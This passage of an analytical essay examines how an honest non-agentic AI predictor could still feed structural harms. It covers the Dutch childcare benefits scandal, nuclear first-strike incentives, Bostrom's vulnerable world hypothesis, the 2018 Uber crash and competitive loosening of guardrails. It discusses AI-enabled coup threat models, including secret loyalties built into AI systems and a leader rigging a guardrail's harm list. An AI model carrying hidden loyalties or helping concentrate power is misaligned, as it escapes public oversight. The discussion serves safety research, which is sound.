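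The result can be starker with three questions. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells a version in which all three employees reject a proposal even though a majority accepts each condition for it. The same could happen at the tax office. Suppose three officials agree to reclaim whole benefits after any error only if fraud is widespread, the policy would deter it, and appeals would protect the innocent. If each official rejects a different condition, all three reject the policy even though a majority accepts each condition.

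| | Fraud is widespread | The policy would deter it | Appeals would protect the innocent | Adopt the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second official | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third official | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one. If the office votes on the premises and applies its own rule, it adopts a policy that all three officials reject.

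Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with avowed purposes will face a conflict between responding to its members and staying consistent. A group that votes only on conclusions responds to its members but may contradict what it has said about the reasons, while a group that votes on reasons stays consistent but may do what most of its members oppose. Pettit argues that groups with avowed purposes will have to put group-level consistency first. He concludes that such groups have minds of their own, although they consist only of people and the way those people are organised.

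The officials could avoid this result fairly easily. If the first official also voted against the claim about deterrence, despite believing it, the claim would fail by two to one and the policy would be rejected. All three have a reason to do something like this. They could also notice the result and think again. Pettit allows that a group may keep its view of the conclusion and revise a premise instead. The problem is more likely to persist when nobody can vote on the whole policy. For example, a ministry might decide that fraud is widespread, a research unit might report that strictness deters it, and a court might rule that the appeals process is adequate, all in different years.

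An honest Predictor would settle many disagreements between officials about facts, but the office could make much the same mistake without any disagreement. Suppose the Predictor gives each of the three premises a probability of 60%, and they are independent. If the office treats anything above 50% as established, it will accept all three and adopt the policy, even though the chance that all three are true is about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). To find this out, the office would have to ask how likely it is that all three are true together.

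The officials' vote falls far short of a goal, because it produces one decision that nobody wanted and that they might reverse the following week. A goal lasts, and in an institution it usually lasts because someone has written it into a law, a budget or a target.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay sums they could not afford. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that basic principles of the rule of law had been violated. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned the following month.

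The tax office used a computer model to score applications for risk. The inquiries support an account in which the model, the law and the drive to recover money each played a different role, which is more complicated than the common story about an algorithm.

The strict reading of the law determined how much families lost. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to account for their childcare costs afterwards. If they could not show that they had paid their full share, the tax office could reclaim everything. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove that it had paid €300 of its share might owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The tax office also refused the usual payment plan to parents it judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence.

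The drive to recover money affected how hard officials looked for errors. In 2013 the Dutch press reported that criminals had used people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently, and ministers promised a tougher line. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes an expectation that the money recovered would cover the cost of fighting fraud. This gave the tax office a reason to reclaim as much as it could from families, whether or not they had cheated.

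The model estimated how likely each application was to be incorrect, and those with high scores went to an official for review. According to Amnesty, the official got no explanation of the score. The model also used Dutch citizenship as a factor, which tended to raise the scores of applicants without it. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration.

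Some families got into difficulty without the model being involved. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency. The tax office had stopped the parents' benefits because it suspected the agency, and many of them waited years for a decision on their objections.

If the tax office had changed only the model, by removing nationality, it would have treated foreign residents more fairly, but families with small errors in their paperwork would still have owed the whole benefit. If the law had instead required families to repay only the unproven €300, the model would still have discriminated, but far fewer people would have lost their homes or savings.

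A more accurate model might even have made things worse. Suppose officials check 1,000 applications a year and find real errors, mostly small ones, in 200. With a better predictor of errors, they might find them in 600, and three times as many families would face full repayment.

The case supports part of what List and Pettit say. The tax office kept pursuing repayment even when people inside it objected. In 2017 one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that the office had treated the families at the childminding agency wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow her advice. Replacing one caseworker or manager would probably have changed little, which makes the risk largely structural.

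The evidence for the voting puzzle is weaker. Parliament passed the law, the courts interpreted it and the tax office pursued the money, and each could treat the others' decisions as settled, much as in a vote taken premise by premise. But many politicians had publicly asked for a tough approach to fraud, and voters had wanted it too, so the goal came from people rather than from the procedure. The institution then kept pursuing it after some of those people could see what it was doing to families.

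### When a leader takes over

An institution's goal can also change suddenly if a few people take control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could make this much easier. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and police, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did these people's work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

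They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace public servants with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, and those loyalties might then spread through the government and the armed forces. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

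A Predictor alone would not remove a leader's dependence on soldiers and police, because replacing them takes AI that acts. LawZero's design is meant to prevent hidden goals, including secret loyalties, but its safety argument doesn't cover a Predictor whose data or prior someone has rigged. Exclusive access to a Predictor would still be dangerous, because good forecasts are valuable to anyone planning to seize power. A leader who could predict how courts, generals and crowds would respond would avoid many of the mistakes that have ruined coups.

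The scaffold's choice among self-confirming forecasts could also matter here. Imagine 100 officers, most of whom would refuse an unlawful order if they expected most of the others to refuse. If the government's trusted system forecasts that 80 will refuse, 80 do, but if it forecasts five, only five do, because the rest expect most of the others to obey. Either forecast would prove accurate, and whoever writes the selection rule decides which one the officers see.

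Bengio and colleagues do consider the concentration of power. One of their examples of a harmful event is the system causing a single actor to accumulate economic, computational or political resources beyond a set limit. But they assume this happens against the guardrail's safety goals, because the Predictor has wrongly rated many steps as safe. A leader who controls the guardrail can remove the event from the list of harms, and the scaffold would then release the answers even if the Predictor estimated the danger perfectly.

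Forecasts alone would probably not decide many coups. Rulers have always had spies and advisers, and most have still needed an army. If officers, judges and journalists also had access to an honest Predictor, they could ask whether a coup was being planned and how many others would resist. A leader's advantage therefore depends largely on whether he can keep the system to himself, which is easier when the same government runs the computers and decides who may use the Predictor.

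### When institutions need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that requires neither a coup nor malicious people. David Krueger, a co-author, thinks most existential risk from AI is structural. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Elections and laws also help keep institutions in line, but they think these protections partly depend on this same reliance on people.

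If AI took over most of this work, institutions could prosper even as people became worse off. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content, much as some governments funded by oil revenue have had little need for their citizens' consent. This could happen gradually, with each company or ministry replacing a few more people for sensible reasons, until people as a whole had too little influence to reverse the change.

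Most of this argument requires AI that acts. A Predictor can't drive lorries, staff a factory or fight a war, so a country that used only Predictors would still need most of its people. But it would need fewer people whose work is to make judgements, such as analysts, caseworkers and advisers, and they are often the ones who notice that an institution is going wrong.

Sandra Palmen could write her memo because the tax office employed her as a lawyer to think about whether it was acting properly. An honest Predictor could have told the managers that they were probably breaking the law, perhaps more reliably than she did, but only if someone had asked. A lawyer can raise the question with managers even if nobody wants it raised.

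One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would see the change coming and stop it. They would still have votes, and many would own shares in the companies growing rich. If they also had honest AI advisers, they could ask whether a new policy would leave them with less influence in 20 years. This reply is strong where citizens can get good answers and act on them together, but less convincing where each person finds that resisting alone leaves them worse off and changes nothing.

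Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society would reliably rescue another. People who lose their place in the economy may look to the state for help, but companies that have grown much richer can use their wealth to influence the state. People might resist through culture, unless AI systems by then produce most of what they read and watch. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast about whole societies over decades, and nobody has tested it the way one could test a risk model. For an honest Predictor, the argument gives reason to worry about who stops asking questions when the experts leave.

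### Did the goals move at all?

A sceptic could say that goals do not "pass" to institutions, because the institutions had them already. The Dutch tax office wanted to recover money before it had a risk model, and leaders wanted to seize power long before there were computers. On this view, a ministry that uses a Predictor without goals does not get its goals from the machine, and the design may only reveal the goals the ministry already had.

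This has much in its favour. Fornasiere and colleagues say that human science is rightly shaped by the questions and interests that affect people's lives, and that this partiality is a condition of responsibility. They don't claim that science or government should be free of interests. If a tax office had to write down the cost it assigns to a wrong accusation, whether €20,000 or nothing, citizens could at least argue about the figure. They couldn't argue about a goal hidden in the weights of a neural network, and often they can't argue about one hidden in an office's habits.

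But a goal can do more damage in an institution that knows more. Suppose the tax office in the first example doesn't know which of its three policies would recover the most money, and picks one at random. On average it will wrongly accuse about 1,770 families. If it has the Predictor's honest estimates and aims only to recover money, it will wrongly accuse 4,600. If it also counts each wrongful accusation as a cost of €20,000, it will wrongly accuse 600. In each case the office's goal stays the same, and better information makes the office much more or much less harmful depending on what that goal is.

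Writing the goal down can also change it. An experienced caseworker may excuse a missing receipt because she can see that the family is honest and struggling. No rule requires this, and her managers may not know about it. If the office replaces her with a scaffold that ranks cases by the money they are likely to bring in, her leniency will disappear unless somebody thinks to add it to the code.

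## Can better prediction push cautious rivals toward harmful choices?

Better information made the tax office more harmful when the office counted only money. Governments with a reasonable goal, such as not being attacked, can also become more dangerous to each other when they learn more. Suppose a predictor works as intended and a government uses it to estimate where a rival keeps its nuclear weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a case like this to illustrate structural risk, but said in 2019 that nobody yet knew how plausible it was. Researchers have since looked more closely at whether AI could find the weapons. An older theory of why wars start suggests that better prediction could also prevent some of them.

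### Why governments hide their weapons

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. When two rivals each have one, neither can gain by attacking first, however bitter their dispute. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) defines strategic stability, in the narrow sense, as a lack of incentives for any country to attempt a disarming first strike.

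Governments protect their nuclear weapons by burying, moving or hiding them. The United States has bombers, missiles in hardened silos, and submarines that stay underwater for months. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Hiding a weapon is usually cheaper than armouring it, as the forum essay *AI and ISR* points out, but it protects the weapon only until an enemy finds it.

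Suppose two governments are in a crisis, and each must decide whether to strike or wait without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government that is deciding. The figures are invented.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | −100 |
| Strike when retaliation is certain | −80 | −60 |
| Strike when most of the rival's launchers can be found | 0 | −60 |

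Let p be the chance that the rival will strike, and S the value of striking a rival that waits. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, and striking is worth S(1 − p) − 60p. Striking is therefore the better choice when

p > (10 − S) / (50 − S).

If retaliation is certain, S is −80 and the threshold is 90/130, or about 69%. If the government can find most of the rival's launchers, S is 0 and the threshold drops to 10/50, or 20%. In both cases, each government prefers that neither strikes, and would wait if it were sure the other would wait too. With the predictor, a much smaller fear of attack is enough to start a war, even though neither government has become more aggressive.

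A government may also strike because it suspects that the other is afraid. Suppose both governments can find each other's launchers, so each should strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20%. If one thinks there is a 25% chance that the other has passed that threshold, it must expect an attack with a probability of at least 25%. It should therefore strike, even if the other government was calm all along. If retaliation were certain, the threshold would be 69%, and the same suspicion would fall far short of it.

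Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) writes that two governments could easily solve it by talking, since both would rather wait. He also cites Robert Powell's argument that rational adversaries would not fall into a spiral of fear. But a promise to wait is harder to believe once the launchers can be found. A government that secretly planned to strike would then make the same promise, because it would do better if its rival waited (0) than if its rival also struck (−60). If retaliation were certain, it would have no reason to lie under these figures.

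The game is much simpler than a real crisis, in which governments make a series of choices and can move their weapons, negotiate, or raise their level of alert. There may be more than two governments involved, and leaders may refuse to kill millions of people even when striking first has the higher expected payoff. The exact thresholds mean little because the payoffs are invented. But as long as peace is the best outcome and being struck while waiting is the worst, making a first strike safer always lowers the threshold.

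It also matters whether both sides have the predictor. If only one does, its threshold falls to 20% while its rival's stays at 69%. The rival may still respond dangerously, for example by preparing to launch as soon as its sensors detect an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better intelligence could push nuclear powers toward this kind of hair-trigger alert, in which they must take increasingly ambiguous signs seriously.

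### Could AI find the submarines and trucks?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the technical evidence in an interview with 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. They think AI will help the side that is searching, but doubt it will help enough to make a first strike safe.

Submarines are hard to find because they are small and can hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy water. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines make so little noise that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals, such as sonar, disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite images of the tiny wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Underwater drones could add more data.

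But the drones have limited endurance, and covering even part of the ocean would take a huge number of them. A rival could sabotage sensors near its own coast, jam signals, or play recordings of a submarine to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. But one side has held a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean.

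Missile trucks look easier for AI to find. Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts can study, and China has displayed its launchers in parades, which gives developers pictures to train models on. In the unclassified studies that Winter-Levy describes, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be. A predictor that shrinks this area would save the attacker time and warheads.

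The defender can respond with simple measures, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys, driving its trucks faster, or moving them under cloud cover. Lalwani points out that the searching side can innovate too, and that the resulting cycle could be unstable.

A more worrying forecast comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which argues that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a lead in AI could then build the means for a first strike faster than a weaker rival could build defences. A non-agentic system could contribute to this, since helping scientists is one of LawZero's three uses for it. But the forecast depends on factories and armed forces keeping pace with the research, which is far from certain.

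All of these arguments must account for the number of weapons an attacker has to find at once. Suppose a predictor has a 95% chance of locating each of ten submarines and a 99% chance of locating each of 100 trucks. If its errors are independent, the chance of finding all of them is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 22%. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so suppose missing a single target is as bad as certain retaliation. Striking a waiting rival is then worth 0.22 × 0 + 0.78 × (−80), or about −62, and the threshold in the game is 64%, only slightly below the original 69%.

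The errors might not be independent, though. If one new method exposed every submarine of the same design, the chance of finding all ten could be close to 95%. Even then, the attacker would have to trust a method it had never been able to test in a war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, another forum essay, similarly argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

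On present evidence, a safe first strike looks unlikely in the near future. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), a technical study of a new Russian weapon, reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate. But a government can act dangerously merely because it believes it might be vulnerable, and it can't see the output of its rival's predictor.

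One advantage of an honest Predictor is that it would report the 22%. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information. A system that showed a president a map of launchers without the odds that the map was complete would be much more dangerous than one that included those odds.

### How prediction could prevent wars

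War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on how a war would end should usually find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon asks why they sometimes fail. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $20 billion. If both put their chances of winning at 50%, each expects to gain $30 billion by fighting, so both would do better with any split that gave each more than $30 billion.

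But if each government thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects $55 billion from fighting, and no split can give both that much. At least one of them is wrong. If they shared what they knew, they could correct the mistake and find a settlement.

Fearon argues that governments often can't reach a settlement they would both prefer to war, because each has private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A weak government may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and a strong one may hide its plans to keep them effective. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had repeatedly offered a compromise, but Russia saw little reason to accept. Japan couldn't prove its army's strength just by claiming it, and revealing its plans would have made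 winning harder.

A predictor that both governments trusted might have helped. It could have examined each side's secrets and told them only that Japan had a 50% chance of winning. Even this could have revealed too much, since the Russians would have realised that they were missing something and might have sent reinforcements. Japan's 50% chance depended partly on attacking before Russia sent them.

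Governments also misjudge how much their rivals care about a dispute. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. To be believed, a government may have to make a sacrifice or take a risk, such as by mobilising its army, and this can make war more likely. If a trusted forecast had shown that Russia would probably fight, Russia would have had less need to demonstrate it.

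Fearon found no clear case in which a rival's tough bargaining convinced leaders that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He suggests that governments may disagree about their strength mainly because war is complicated and they reason about it badly. A predictor could correct such errors using public evidence, without either side giving up a secret, and this may be its most realistic contribution to peace.

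A shared predictor wouldn't prevent every war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining any particular war is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, the predictor might make wars rarer, but nobody could count on it to prevent war in a given crisis.

Agreement about the future can even cause a war. Suppose a territory yields $100 billion a year for ten years. Country B has a 70% chance of winning a war now, but its rival A is growing stronger, so from next year B's chance will be only 30%. A war would cost each side $150 billion, and the winner would keep all the territory's remaining income.

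If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 150, or $550 billion. If it waits, A can give it all of the first year's income, $100 billion. After that, A needs to offer only what B could expect from fighting later, which is 0.3 × 900 − 150, or $120 billion. B gets at most $220 billion by waiting, so it attacks.

Both countries would prefer a deal that gave B $600 billion and A $400 billion over the ten years, since A can expect only $150 billion from a war now. But A can't bind itself to keep paying once it is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and thinks fear of a rising rival has caused more wars than fear of a surprise attack. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk war partly because they expected Russia to keep growing stronger. A perfect forecast of A's rise wouldn't make A's promises more reliable, and might alert B in time to attack.

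*Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies the same argument to AI. It suggests that a country about to fall far behind in AI might attack while it still could, and that countries' inability to make binding promises would matter more than missing information. One proposed remedy is hardware that could verify promises about AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests such hardware could help a government show that its AI work won't undermine another country's nuclear deterrent.

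### When forecasts calm and when they alarm

A forecast of who would win a war is most useful for peace when both sides see and believe it. If only one side has it, the other may keep overestimating its own chances, as Russia did. By contrast, a forecast of where an opponent's weapons are makes striking first more attractive, which also leaves fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

In the earlier example, the disputed territory is worth $100 billion and war costs each country $20 billion. If attacking first brings no advantage, both countries prefer any division that leaves each with between $30 billion and $70 billion to war. If whichever country attacks first has a 60% chance of winning, each can expect $40 billion from a surprise attack, so only divisions that give each between $40 billion and $60 billion are safe. If the attacker's chance is 75%, each expects $55 billion, and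 no division can give both that much. Fearon doubts that governments often face so large an advantage, and thinks it more likely that the advantage of striking first makes other disputes harder to settle.

The same predictor could therefore calm or alarm two rivals, depending on what they asked. If both asked whether enough of their own weapons would survive a surprise attack and got a truthful yes, they would have less reason to fear each other. If one secretly asked where the other's trucks were, it would have a reason to strike, and the other would have a reason to worry about what its rival had learned. Telling the exposed side which locations were known might help if it had time to move its trucks, but few governments would willingly give up that advantage.

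Forecasts of a rival's intentions are harder to classify, because an accurate warning can give diplomats time to prevent a war and a false alarm can start one. *Out of the Loop Again* describes VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union built to assess the risk of an American first strike. A rival that never sees such an estimate can't easily correct it. The evidence can also be ambiguous, since a government that sends its missile trucks out of their bases may be protecting them from an attack or preparing one. An honest Predictor would have to reflect both possibilities in its answer, but a leader under pressure might hear only the more alarming one.

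Publishing the estimate would let the rival dispute it, but it could also lead both sides to attack. Suppose both governments see a forecast that each has a 30% chance of striking. If their launchers can be found, both strike, because 30% is above the 20% threshold. Both would wait if retaliation were certain, so a secure second strike also deters attacks prompted by bad forecasts.

Sharing a predictor would be difficult. Each government would want to know who had trained it and whether the other had planted false evidence, and neither would readily hand over its war plans. They would be more likely to agree on a predictor that used only public evidence, although it would have less information.

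### Discoveries that change what people want to do

A predictor could also increase danger by speeding up science. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). He asks whether the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

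He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

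Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | His example | What leads to disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want mass destruction |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike becomes safe | A few powerful governments have strong incentives to act |
| 2b | Global warming is several times worse than in reality | Very many people have small incentives to do slight damage |
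| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | People misjudge a hidden danger |

Only Type 1 requires something like malice, and even there some people might act from delusion or curiosity. In Types 2a and 2b, people with ordinary motives cause the disaster because they have incentives to act in ways that lead to it. In Type 0, nobody wants the harm, and even people who cooperated perfectly would go ahead because they expected the benefits to outweigh it.

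A faster scientific predictor could bring a Type 1 discovery sooner or make a known method easier to use. Suppose one person in a million would use the resulting weapon if they could make it. If only 10,000 specialists could make it, probably none would use it, but if 100 million people could, about 100 would. A guardrail could block help with the discovery, but it couldn't recall a method once someone had published it. The predictor could also speed up vaccines and other defences, so the danger depends heavily on whether the weapon or the defences arrive first. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development.

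As an example of Type 2a, Bostrom imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. He notes that American war plans leaned more toward striking first in a crisis before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers gained fairly secure second-strike capabilities. Restraint by one government may not help much, because a rival could still make the discovery. Checking users for bad intentions would help even less, since the users would be defence ministries doing their ordinary work.

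The predictor could raise or lower the risk of Type 2b. It might discover a cheap industrial process that slowly poisons the air, or a clean one that is cheaper still. Accurate forecasts of the damage wouldn't be enough to stop people from using the polluting process. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many people.

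Better prediction helps most directly with Type 0. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A good predictor might have questioned the assumption if there was any hint in the evidence that it was wrong.

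But faster science also creates more chances for mistakes. If a predictor catches 80% of hidden dangers and scientists run ten times as many risky experiments, the total danger doubles (10 × 0.2 = 2). Risk assessment also reduces danger only if somebody acts on it, and scientists afraid of falling behind an enemy might go ahead despite a predicted 1% chance of disaster. Bostrom notes that the builders of the first atomic bomb could have faced this choice, since they feared that Germany would get one first. He would count such a disaster as Type 2a, because incentives would have driven it.

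In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns about the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Bostrom's general solution would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance, and he imagines citizens wearing cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock. He says he leaves aside most of the arguments against such measures, but they are serious. A government with those powers could be very hard to remove, and a leader who seized control of it would have little to fear from the public.

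The hypothesis is also hard to test. Another century without a catastrophe wouldn't refute it, because it includes no date for the black ball. Bostrom calls its truth an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. His distinction between malice and incentives holds whether or not the hypothesis is true. A predictor that made submarines easier to find could raise the chance of nuclear war in a crisis from 1% to 2%. That is far below Bostrom's "almost certain" devastation, but it would still be a very good reason not to build the predictor.

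## Does competition lead operators to loosen safeguards or add agency?

A government that decided not to build a submarine-finding predictor would still worry that its rival might build one. Companies face a milder form of this problem. A company that sells access to an honest predictor has to decide how strict to make the guardrail and how much the scaffold may do without asking a person. Customers who dislike its decisions can go to a competitor.

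### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they hoped to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

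The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its inquiry nine months after that article appeared. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more technical explanation involving two separate braking systems.

One belonged to Uber's own driving software, which first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements whenever the label changed. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms and had built in a delay. By then it could no longer prevent the crash, and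 Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

The other system was Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the car had no way to resolve conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

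Zwetsloot and Dafoe were therefore right that a working brake might well have saved her, but they were too quick to rule out a fault in the car's perception software. The motive they describe is also less certain than they suggest. When they wrote, the official explanation, from the NTSB's preliminary report, was that Uber had disabled emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). A company might want to reduce erratic behavior for its passengers' comfort or for everyone's safety.

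Most of the evidence of competitive pressure comes from Business Insider, which spoke to seven current and former employees later that year. They said Uber was far behind its rivals and that managers feared for their jobs. In November 2017 a member of the product team asked engineers to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre can cause a crash if other drivers aren't paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler driving would also give a smoother ride. The engineers may have believed the safety explanation but reached it more easily because it suited their managers.

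Competition is easier to see in Uber's staffing. About five months before the crash, the company went from two safety operators in each car to one. The NTSB connects this change to a new tablet that made it simpler to take notes. Employees told Business Insider that the change also let Uber log more miles without hiring more people, when the whole industry treated miles driven as a measure of progress. The operator, alone in the car that night, was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

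When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put the second operator back and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's brake could stay on. The technical obstacle had been real, but Uber overcame it within nine months once it had a strong enough reason.

Anyone who sets a guardrail faces much the same choice as Uber's engineers between false alarms and missed dangers. A car that brakes for every shadow is unusable, and so is a predictor that answers "noprediction" to every other question. False alarms annoy the passenger or the paying customer, while a missed danger may kill someone else, such as a pedestrian.

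### Two companies and their guardrails

Suppose two companies sell access to equally honest predictors. Each can set its guardrail's threshold α at 1 (strict) or 2 (loose). A strict guardrail releases an answer only if the answer multiplies the odds of harm by less than about 2.7. A loose one raises that limit to about 7.4. Customers prefer the predictor that refuses them less often. The table shows one company's yearly profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures.

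| | Rival is strict | Rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 4 |
| Loose | 14 | 8 |

Loosening its guardrails raises the company's profit by 4 whatever the rival does, from 10 to 14 if the rival is strict and from 4 to 8 if the rival is loose. The rival can make the same calculation, so both companies loosen their guardrails and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each by staying strict. The public bears the harm from the answers that strict guardrails would have blocked, and the table doesn't include that harm.

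This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a company earns more with the loose setting even if it is certain its rival will stay strict. That makes it harder to escape than the missile crisis in the previous section, where each government would wait if it were sure the other would. Better forecasts don't help, because an honest answer from the company's own predictor would be that the loose setting earns more.

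Replacing the people in charge would make little difference, because new managers would face the same payoffs. A conscientious company can refuse to loosen its safeguards, but if its rival loosens, the company earns 4 while the rival earns 14, and customers who want the risky answers can buy them from the rival. The harm is smaller than if both had loosened, but perhaps not by much.

Now suppose a company with a loose guardrail must always pay a penalty P. Against a strict rival, it earns 14 − P by loosening and 10 by staying strict. Against a loose rival, it earns 8 − P by loosening and 4 by staying strict. Strictness is better in both cases if P is more than 4. Both companies then stay strict and earn 10 each, without ever paying the penalty. That is 2 more than each earned without the rule, so companies might sensibly ask for it themselves. If inspectors caught only a quarter of offenders,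 however, the penalty would have to exceed 16.

The companies might also manage without a penalty if they compete year after year and can see each other's settings. Each could promise to stay strict for as long as the other does. Breaking the promise would gain a company 4 in the first year and lose it 2 in every later year. If it values each year's profit at a fraction d of the previous year's, it will keep the promise when

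2d / (1 − d) > 4,

which means that d must be greater than two thirds. Most established businesses are more patient than that. But the arrangement breaks down if a company can loosen its guardrail secretly, or if it thinks one of them is about to capture the whole market and there will be no later years to lose.

In some markets, unlike the one in the table, competition could favour caution. A hospital that has to answer for its patients might pay more for the strict predictor. Carmakers likewise advertise how well their cars protect the people inside. Competition mainly erodes safety when the harm falls on someone other than the customer, such as a pedestrian like Herzberg.

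### When the winner takes everything

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that the risk of being hurt by a disaster may not be enough to make competing companies careful. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

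A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. It also takes on an extra risk of ε/n, because it might have won anyway and now has a less safe AI. The gain and the loss balance when

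s = μ / (en),

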